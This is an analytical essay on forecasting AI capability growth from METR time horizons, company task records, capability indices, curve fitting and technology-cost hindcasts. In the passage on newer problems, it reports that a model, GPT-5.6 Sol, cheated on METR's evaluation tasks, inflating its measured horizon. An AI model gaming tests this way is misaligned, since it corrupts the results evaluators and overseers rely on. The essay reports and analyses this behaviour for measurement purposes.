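The best evidence on the size of the measurement gap comes from AI companies' records of their own work. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person. Google DeepMind released similar data for a single period, and OpenAI updated its own in November.

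Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared these records with the benchmarks. On real tasks, agents succeeded 80% of the time when the tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. Naam also estimated these 80% horizons from the models' scores on the capabilities index, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times too long. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, was off by a factor of more than 100.

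Naam's figure for OpenAI is generous. Naam adjusted the success rate upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break.

Some gap was expected, because METR's human times come from people new to a project, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If this explains a factor of ten, a further factor of three or four in Naam's data remains unexplained.

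By the formula above, a constant 33-fold gap delays arrival by about 18 months if the doubling time is three and a half months, or 35 months if it is seven. Naam accepts this logic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, but mainly argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

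### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So they did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At a success rate of about 23%, the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

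METR's logistic curve can turn these four numbers into horizons, if each group of tasks counts as having a single length (2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints). The answer depends heavily on the success rate:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
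| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the growth of OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index as 16.4 points a year, or one doubling every 3.7 months by the rule of thumb. Progress on real work at 35% success kept pace with the index. At 50% it lagged a little, and at 80% there was hardly any, which would mean that the gap between real work and the index at 80% almost tripled in seven months.

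The last row is the weakest because it extends a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. Its result is still close to Naam's 16 minutes, and it suggests that the benchmarks and the office records diverged because the agents got much better at long tasks but only slightly more dependable on short ones.

One possible cause is that some failures are unrelated to task length. Suppose that 15% of requests fail because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be short and stay short for a long time even as its skill improved. Kwa describes the same problem in benchmarks, where every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero if 2% of the tasks are faulty.

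Success rates are also hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but at only a quarter of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a team splits its requests evenly between the two, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If three quarters of the requests are for code, the rate falls to 39%, though the agents are no worse. The success rate can therefore understate progress if researchers start delegating harder tasks, or overstate it if they learn which tasks agents do well. In September OpenAI said that staff were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before, which suggests that the rate understates progress.

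The records also depend on how much help is allowed. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. That is much longer than 16 minutes. But a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also left out the tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine.

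### What a growing gap would do to a forecast

If the gap did keep growing, it would slow the growth of real ability. Real ability is the benchmark level divided by the gap, so the growth rates subtract. With B for the benchmark's doubling time and G for the gap's, the doubling time R of real ability satisfies:

1/R = 1/B − 1/G

Suppose the benchmark level doubles every four months and the ratio between it and real ability, the gap, doubles every six. Real ability then doubles every R months, where 1/R = 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, so it doubles only once a year. Over two years the benchmark level would rise 64-fold, the gap 16-fold and real ability fourfold.

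Extrapolation from Naam's figures for OpenAI would take the 80% horizon on benchmarks from nine hours to more than three months of work by October 2028, and the horizon on real tasks from 16 minutes to about an hour. The real-task horizon would have to double about five times to get from 16 minutes to an eight-hour day. That would take 20 months if the gap between benchmarks and real tasks stays constant, and nearly five years if the gap keeps growing at this rate.

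It is mathematically possible, though hard to believe, that an AI could reliably finish three-month projects in tests but only one-hour tasks in the company that built it. Naam's comparison covers only four months, in which METR's trend would predict about one doubling. Because the data shift whenever staff change their requests, one doubling is too little to show whether the gap grows steadily or jumped once.

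The gap could also shrink. An engineer who knows a project has the greatest advantage over a newcomer on short tasks, because the newcomer spends most of the time learning the background. On a month-long task the newcomer has time to catch up. So as AI moves to longer tasks, the part of the gap that comes from METR's choice of people should get smaller. If the gap halved every year while the benchmark result doubled every four months, real ability would double every three months.

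There is also a reason to expect the gap between measured and real performance to grow. AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. Kwa notes that to build a benchmark that never overstated real performance, METR would have to make more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic's index also covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If so, part of the measured doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress comes from the growing gap. METR thinks the index could also understate the improvement, because automating more research tasks may speed up progress further.

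### Complaints about METR's chart

Critics of METR's chart have found many flaws in it. Each flaw's effect on a forecast depends on whether it moves the whole line up or down, which changes the predicted arrival date by a fixed amount, or changes the line's slope.

Requiring a success rate higher than 50% mostly shifts the trend line later. *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that a one-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 15 minutes at 80%, and that real tasks often require 95% or more. If the same curve held at the extremes, a 95% horizon would be about 19 times shorter than a 50% one, a delay of 15 months if horizons double every three and a half months. Kwa cautions that METR's 80% horizons aren't independent estimates, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. Measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks at every length, far more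 than METR has.

Differences between kinds of work can move the line much further. Kwa reports that METR's method gives similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an AI must look at a computer screen and operate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A hundredfold gap means a delay of about two years at the fast growth rate, if these skills improve as quickly as software skills do. A reader who replied to Witkin thought METR's follow-up work had probably refuted the prediction that exponential growth would stay confined to software.

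Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. Each task had about three successful attempts, mostly by people METR's staff had found through their professional network. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so most of them earned more by working slowly, despite bonuses for speed. METR's defenders reply that these problems affect every task alike and leave the slope unchanged. Witkin answers that better timing would flatten the line, because an expert may finish a "long" task in a fraction of the measured time, while a very short task can't get much shorter. Models may also have seen the answers to some tasks in their training data. Witkin could match 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in the main collection to their descriptions, and found that eleven had public solutions and another ten were themselves public.

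Witkin is right that the errors are uneven, but they don't all change the slope of the trend line in the same direction. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, METR found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence that the human times are inflated. The inflation is greatest for short tasks, so correcting it would make the line steeper.

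Such errors matter more when the trend line covers fewer years. The longest time horizon rose from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to one hour in early 2025, which is 10.8 doublings. If METR overestimated the lengths of its long tasks by a factor of four and got the short ones right, the correction would remove two of those doublings and lengthen the doubling time from seven months to less than nine. But the rise from one hour in February 2025 to twelve in February 2026 is only 3.6 doublings. If the tasks that METR rated at twelve hours really took three, and the one-hour tasks were right, that year had only 1.6 doublings, and the recent speed-up would disappear because the doubling time would be more than seven months.

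Kwa concedes this point. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so errors in the human times hardly affect the long-run trend. But METR never timed anyone on most of the long tasks. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham points out that if METR has misjudged the lengths of those tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 was close to a test of whether its errors are constant. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. If the old tasks had skewed every model's time horizon by the same factor, all the estimates would have moved in the same proportion. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Changing about half of the tasks raised the estimated growth rate since 2024 by about a fifth, whereas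 Witkin expected better measurement to lower it.

Each point on the chart is uncertain because there are few long tasks. Only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 mostly fell, so one or two extra successes could noticeably shift a model's horizon. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. Those two figures are less than one doubling apart, but the full interval covers three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate.

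Cheating is a newer problem. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating on some tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. The two figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Since some models cheat much more than others, the choice of scoring rule can also change the slope of the trend line.

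A last complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average score was about three and none scored above eight, whereas writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Witkin thinks the headline result should have come from the messier half of the tasks, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. METR replies that horizons grew at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks. This is decent evidence that mild messiness shortens horizons without changing how fast they grow, but METR had no very messy tasks to test.

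### The developer trial and what followed

One way around these problems is to measure whether AI helps people do their own jobs. METR tried this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

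Sceptics have often cited the trial, but it tested the tools of early 2025. METR ran a second trial late that year and followed it up in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though a small slowdown couldn't be ruled out for either group. These estimates were less reliable because many developers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This probably removed the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger.

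Surveys let people keep using their AI tools, but they rely on people's own impressions of their productivity, which the first trial discredited. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees reported speed-ups as high as twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

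Productivity and time horizon are different quantities, so the trials don't show that the time horizons were wrong by any particular factor. Kwa explains that doubling a time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if an AI needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Between the two trials, the best horizon on METR's chart rose from about one hour to about five, while the developers who took part in both went from 19% slower with AI to perhaps 18% faster.

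## Does the forecast depend on the measure and the curve chosen?

Two forecasters can agree on every test result and still disagree about how fast AI is improving if they plot the results on different scales. The table compares four models on METR's 50% time horizon and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the index scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| From | To | Time between releases | Gain in ECI | Gain in time horizon |
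|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 months | 15.6 points | 57 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 5 months | 8.2 points | 2 h 34 min |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 5.0 points | 8 h 26 min |

The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 was smaller than the previous step on the index, but more than three times as large as the previous step on the time horizon. Some of this is noise, since index scores have errors of a point or two and Opus 4.6 wasn't quite the top model on the index when it came out. But across all the top models since September 2024, the index has risen in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon in hours has risen ever more steeply.

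Most of the contrast comes from the units. With E for the index score and H for the horizon, the rule of thumb of five index points per doubling becomes:

H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

A steady rise in the index, E, is therefore an exponential rise in the time horizon, H, and the two charts are nearly identical apart from the labels on the vertical axis. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* compares Anthropic's version of the index with the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and reports an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit.

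The forecast depends heavily on the scale used to extrapolate. The best horizon was about one hour in February 2025 and twelve hours in February 2026. A straight line through those two points on an ordinary scale adds eleven hours a year and reaches a month of work, 167 hours, in 2040. On a logarithmic scale, the line multiplies the horizon by twelve every year and reaches a month in early 2027.

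### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

On an interval scale, each unit means the same amount of whatever the scale measures. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 21. Anyone who says that AI progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down needs such a scale. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks (20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10).

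Epoch AI presents its index as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be just as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Other things that people care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores four. The index has a subtler version of the problem. It places each model on its scale by fitting benchmark scores with the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses. On a typical benchmark, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above. The climb from 50% to 88% therefore counts for twice as much as the climb from 27% to 50%, but only because of the curve chosen. Another S-shaped curve might fit the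 scores about as well and space the models differently. Lewis grants that this affects the details more than the overall picture.

The exponential growth in time horizons may depend on the measure, even though an hour is a real unit. Lewis noticed that METR's horizons closely follow the share of its tasks that a model completes, doubling with roughly every six percentage points. Steady gains in the number of tasks solved therefore appear as exponential gains in hours. Lewis thinks this happens because the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, the exponential on METR's chart may reflect how people slow down on hard problems, and AI's ability could be growing linearly.

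Lewis also points out that if hours literally measured capability, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. METR's corrected figures put the two models' horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. This is a good argument against calling Opus 4.6 "more than twice as capable", but a weaker one against using hours at all. Employers pay for work by the hour, and someone who wants to know when AI will finish month-long software tasks can forecast the horizon without a theory of capability.

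Even within METR's chart, equal steps can differ in difficulty. To estimate a horizon, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose fairly evenly outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

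Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, on all twelve scores they tried. The correction mostly affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason why tasks longer than METR's 30-hour maximum should keep the same even spacing in difficulty. If difficulty barely rises over some range of longer tasks, the horizon could jump with little improvement in the models. If it rises unusually fast, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving.

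METR (2026) tried eleven alternatives to its standard method of turning successes and failures into a horizon, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine, because the better record on short tasks produced a steeper curve. At the recent doubling time, a factor of 1.5 shifts the forecast by about two months, so the choice of method matters much less than the choice of scale for extrapolation.

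### What survives without equal units

Any sensible change of units leaves the models' ranking unchanged. A model that scores higher on a good test is probably better at what the test covers, even if nobody can say by how much.

A forecast of the index score is also useful even if a point is not always worth the same, because anyone can check it against the next release. Epoch AI extended its straight line to January 1, 2027, and got a score of 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new top model. Restating that forecast as the logarithm or square of the index would not change the date, because each reaches its corresponding value when the index reaches 170.

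Claims that AI progress is "exponential" or "slowing" are clear only if they name a measure. The time horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially, but "AI is improving exponentially" has no settled meaning unless we specify what is doubling.

### Goodman's riddle

Even after a forecaster settles on one measure, the past data fit many patterns that agree so far and diverge later. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if they are all grue.

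Goodman rejected the usual objection that "grue" is a trick because its definition contains a date. He argued that somebody who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would find "green" just as contrived, because they would have to define it as grue for things examined before 2030 and bleen for the rest. His own solution was that people are entitled to project "green" because they have long done so successfully, while nobody has a record of projecting "grue". Whether or not that solution is right, the examined emeralds alone don't determine which word to project.

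Several plausible curves can fit the same AI capability data. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's time-horizon data: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two that bend upwards, and one that levels off. All four fitted equally well. Moss then used the curves to estimate when the time horizon would reach 125 years of human work. The straight line gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, and one of the upward-bending curves gave July 2028 to March 2032.

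A simplified example shows how late the difference can appear. Two growth patterns both start from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of three and a half months. In one, the doubling time stays constant, while in the other, each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. The second pattern is plausible because, extended backwards, it puts GPT-2's two-second horizon in the spring of 2019, within a few months of that model's release.

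| Months after November 2026 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 5% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 131 hours | 134 hours |
| 12 | 431 hours | 508 hours |
| 24 | 2.3 working years | 5.8 working years |
| 36 | 25 working years | 345 working years |
| 70 | 21,000 working years | no limit |

After six months the two patterns differ by about 2%, far less than the error in any of METR's estimates, but after three years they differ almost fourteenfold.

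### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Forecasters often choose the curve that most closely follows the points they already have. This favours flexible curves. A quadratic includes the straight line as a special case, so it can never fit the same points worse, and a curve with enough bends can pass through every point and still give absurd predictions for the next month. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Such comparisons can rule out curves that describe the past badly, but Moss's four curves had all passed this kind of test.

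A stricter test is to hide some of the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, did this for four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools

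Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. For the time horizon, it first fitted the curves to the data up to January 2024 and measured each curve's errors in predicting later results, mainly over the following six months. It then added one more data point, refitted every curve and repeated the test until the data ran out.

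On three of the metrics, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024 and work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, and there was no sign of a speed-up.

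The size of the speed-up also depends on the curve. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated a speed-up of 90% for the index, starting in April 2024, and 40% for the time horizon, starting in October 2024. In the April 2026 study, several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

There are two explanations for the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for conditions like WeirdML's, whereas the other three metrics are mostly programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Lewis suspects that the way the other metrics are built makes progress look faster. Benchmark makers want tests that separate the current models, and after 2024 they produced many new ones that suit reasoning models and separate them sharply, which would stretch the scale just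 as those models arrived. METR's collection might have a similar problem where its very short tasks give way to longer ones. A single unchanging test like WeirdML would avoid this effect and show no speed-up. Epoch AI's explanation would lead to the same result, though, and there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The April study doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

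Held-out data also can't show when a new trend will begin. In 2026, Epoch AI could sort the models into two groups because it already knew that reasoning models were a new departure, but a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no second line to draw. The winning pair of lines is a good guide only for as long as AI companies keep building the same sort of model. And a test of six-month forecasts can't distinguish between patterns that diverge only after two years. To choose between those, a forecaster needs a view about what is driving the growth.

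### Which score matters?

Even a perfect forecast of an AI's score may not show what the AI will be able to do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. But it argues that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which real-world ability.

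The page's example is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity has fallen smoothly enough to extrapolate. But no one could have worked out in advance how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess, because people have to build the model and let it play to find out. Nor could anyone work out in advance the point at which an AI could kill everyone, the ability that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

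The objection is strongest against abstract scores. Epoch AI partly answers it by converting index scores into expected results on particular benchmarks, but this only links one score to others. Time horizons do better because they refer to work that people recognise. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their milestone partly because Richard Ngo argues that an AI which outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would surpass people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Another reason was that new employees tend to become useful after about a month, once they have learned how a company works. But Ngo's argument covers all kinds of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues measured software and research tasks, so the milestone is an informed guess.

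Uncertainty about thresholds can be larger than any of the measurement errors. Going from a month of work to the 125 years in Moss's forecast takes about 10.6 doublings, or three years at the recent doubling time and six at the older seven-month one. Two people who accept the same trend line could therefore disagree by several years about when AI will transform the economy because they have different thresholds in mind. AI can also pass a threshold without changing the trend. Lewis thinks AI agents have already transformed how programmers work, yet METR's line kept rising at its usual pace while this happened.

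Extending an exponential curve cannot give a date for artificial general intelligence, if AGI means an AI with at least a 50% chance of completing any task that expert humans can, however long. Kwa and colleagues point out that such an AI would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 50%. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential before AGI arrived. It does so in the right-hand column of the table above, where the horizon becomes infinite in September 2032. That date depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes 5% less time than the last. If each took 10% less, the horizon would become infinite in October 2029.

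## How well have trends predicted other technologies and populations?

AI capability trends are only a few years old, so nobody can yet check a ten-year forecast based on one. Many other technologies have decades of records, which researchers can use for hindcasts. In a hindcast, they make a forecast from the data available at a past date and compare it with what happened next.

### The costs of 62 technologies

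Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer. For each one they had an unbroken yearly record, between 10 and 39 years long, of how much people produced and what one unit cost after inflation. They compared six formulas, of which two are well known:

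- **Moore's law**, in a general form: cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- **Wright's law**, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936: cost falls by the same percentage every time the total amount ever produced doubles.

The researchers fitted each formula to the early part of a technology's cost record, forecast the later costs, and repeated this from every possible starting year. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of formula made little difference. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

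Moore's law and Wright's law gave nearly the same forecasts because, as Nagy and colleagues found, production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, while under Wright's law they fall as people make more of the product and learn from doing so. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and total production doubles every three years, then the cost falls by 20% every three years, which is the kind of steady decline over time that Moore's law describes.

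Telling the two laws apart would require technologies whose production fell sharply, and the data contained hardly any. The hindcasts therefore show that costs kept falling while production kept growing, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when effort stops growing. Agreement between the two laws isn't much reassurance either, because in a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), they nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

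### How forecast errors grow

Saying that a trend is "fairly predictable" is of little use unless one can also say how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a formula for this and tested it on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + noise

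The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The noise is a random shock of typical size K. Shocks last in a random walk, so if a shortage of materials pushes up the price of solar panels, the forecaster starts from the new, higher price and does not expect it to drop back to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave better forecasts on average than fitting a line through all the points, especially for the next few years.

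To make a forecast, one takes the average change over the past m years and extends it from the latest value. There are two sources of error. New shocks accumulate, which adds t to the variance after t years. The estimate of the drift is also a little wrong, because it comes from only m noisy changes, and this mistake grows in proportion to the distance of the forecast, which adds t²/m. Together:

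error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The typical error is the square root of this variance. With six years of past changes (m = 6), a forecast three years ahead has a variance of (3 + 9/6)K² = 4.5K², so its typical error is about 2.1 times the yearly noise. A forecast six years ahead has a variance of (6 + 36/6)K² = 12K² and a typical error of about 3.5 times the yearly noise. The table extends the calculation to a longer record.

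| Years ahead | Typical error with 6 years of data | Typical error with 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 3 | 2.1 K | 1.8 K |
| 6 | 3.5 K | 2.7 K |
| 12 | 6.0 K | 4.1 K |

Future shocks and uncertainty about the growth rate contribute equally to forecast error when someone forecasts as far ahead as the record goes back. Further ahead, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. A longer record reduces that uncertainty but not the effect of future shocks, so even five times as much data leaves a sizeable error.

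For solar modules, K was about 0.15 and the cost had been falling by about 10% a year. The typical error in a six-year forecast is 3.5 K, or a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. That is nearly as large as the expected fall in cost over those six years, a factor of 1.8.

In their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond deliberately used only six years of cost data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, likely because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this and got a good match, but they had chosen its value to fit the errors. When they estimated it directly from the cost records, they got a lower value, which the tests rejected.

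A forecaster with a short record also has to estimate K, which makes surprises more common. With six years of data, the two corrections together raise the multiples from 2.1 and 3.5 to nearly 4 and about 6.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to 35 years, although only five technologies had records long enough to test that length. Older data were therefore still informative about the current rate, which might be a reason to give some weight to AI's older doubling time of seven months as well as the recent one of three and a half months. In the longest-range forecasts, real progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but the evidence for this bias was weak for forecasts up to eleven years ahead.

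Experts don't obviously do better than trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### Which technologies have long records?

For these results, Nagy and colleagues used whatever records they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap and measured the technology in a unit whose function stayed the same. This selection favours steady technologies, because it excludes products that disappeared after five years or changed so much that their old unit lost its meaning.

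Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they left out included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, as well as crude oil, maize and petrol. This is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement over the whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Someone forecasting partway through a record would not have known whether the technology would end up among the 53. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various parts of the data made little difference to their results. That is reassuring about the technologies they had, but the check could not cover those that left no record.

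Like these cost trends, AI capability trends are noisy and roughly exponential, and the money and effort behind them have grown quickly at the same time. But a cost trend describes a product that already works, such as a solar panel, and measures it in a unit that people understand. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks concerns something AI has not done before, and METR has had to replace many of its tasks along the way. Farmer and Lafond had a milder form of this problem with televisions, whose quality improved so much that the price of "one television" hardly measured the same thing by the end of the record.

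AI's time horizon has also grown faster than any cost in the collection has fallen. The fastest to fall was the cost of DNA sequencing, which halved about every ten months. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and K rose by about three quarters of a point for every point of yearly improvement. Nobody has tested whether that pattern continues at the speed of AI. If it does, the multiples in the table apply to a large K for AI, so a forecast several years ahead is much less certain than one for solar panels.

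### Infinity on a Friday

In November 1960, *Science* published a formula for world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics expert at the University of Illinois, created it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

They started with an idea about cooperation. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply until they crowd one another out. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might solve its problems better and grow faster. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the growth rate, which stays constant in exponential growth, rises with the population N, and they used 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years to find out how steeply. It turned out to be almost proportional to N, which gives:

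dN/dt = N²/C, and therefore N = C / (t₀ − t)

Here C is a constant and t₀ is the date on which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. The exact version of their fit was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population doubles each time the remaining years halve, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Some forecasters fit METR's data with doubling times that also shrink, but by much less each time. Both curves reach infinity because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

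The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. They put their own uncertainty at five and a half years. They chose 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the equation's predictions with the dates when the real population passed round numbers. Those dates and the current figure come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

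| Date | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

For a long time, the equation predicted population growth better than demographers did. Demographers wrote to *Science* to call it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but their own projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, as the economist Javier Birchenall notes in a recent essay in the same journal. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes him as saying that the equation "consistently outperformed" them. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists follow-up articles titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule"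 (1987).

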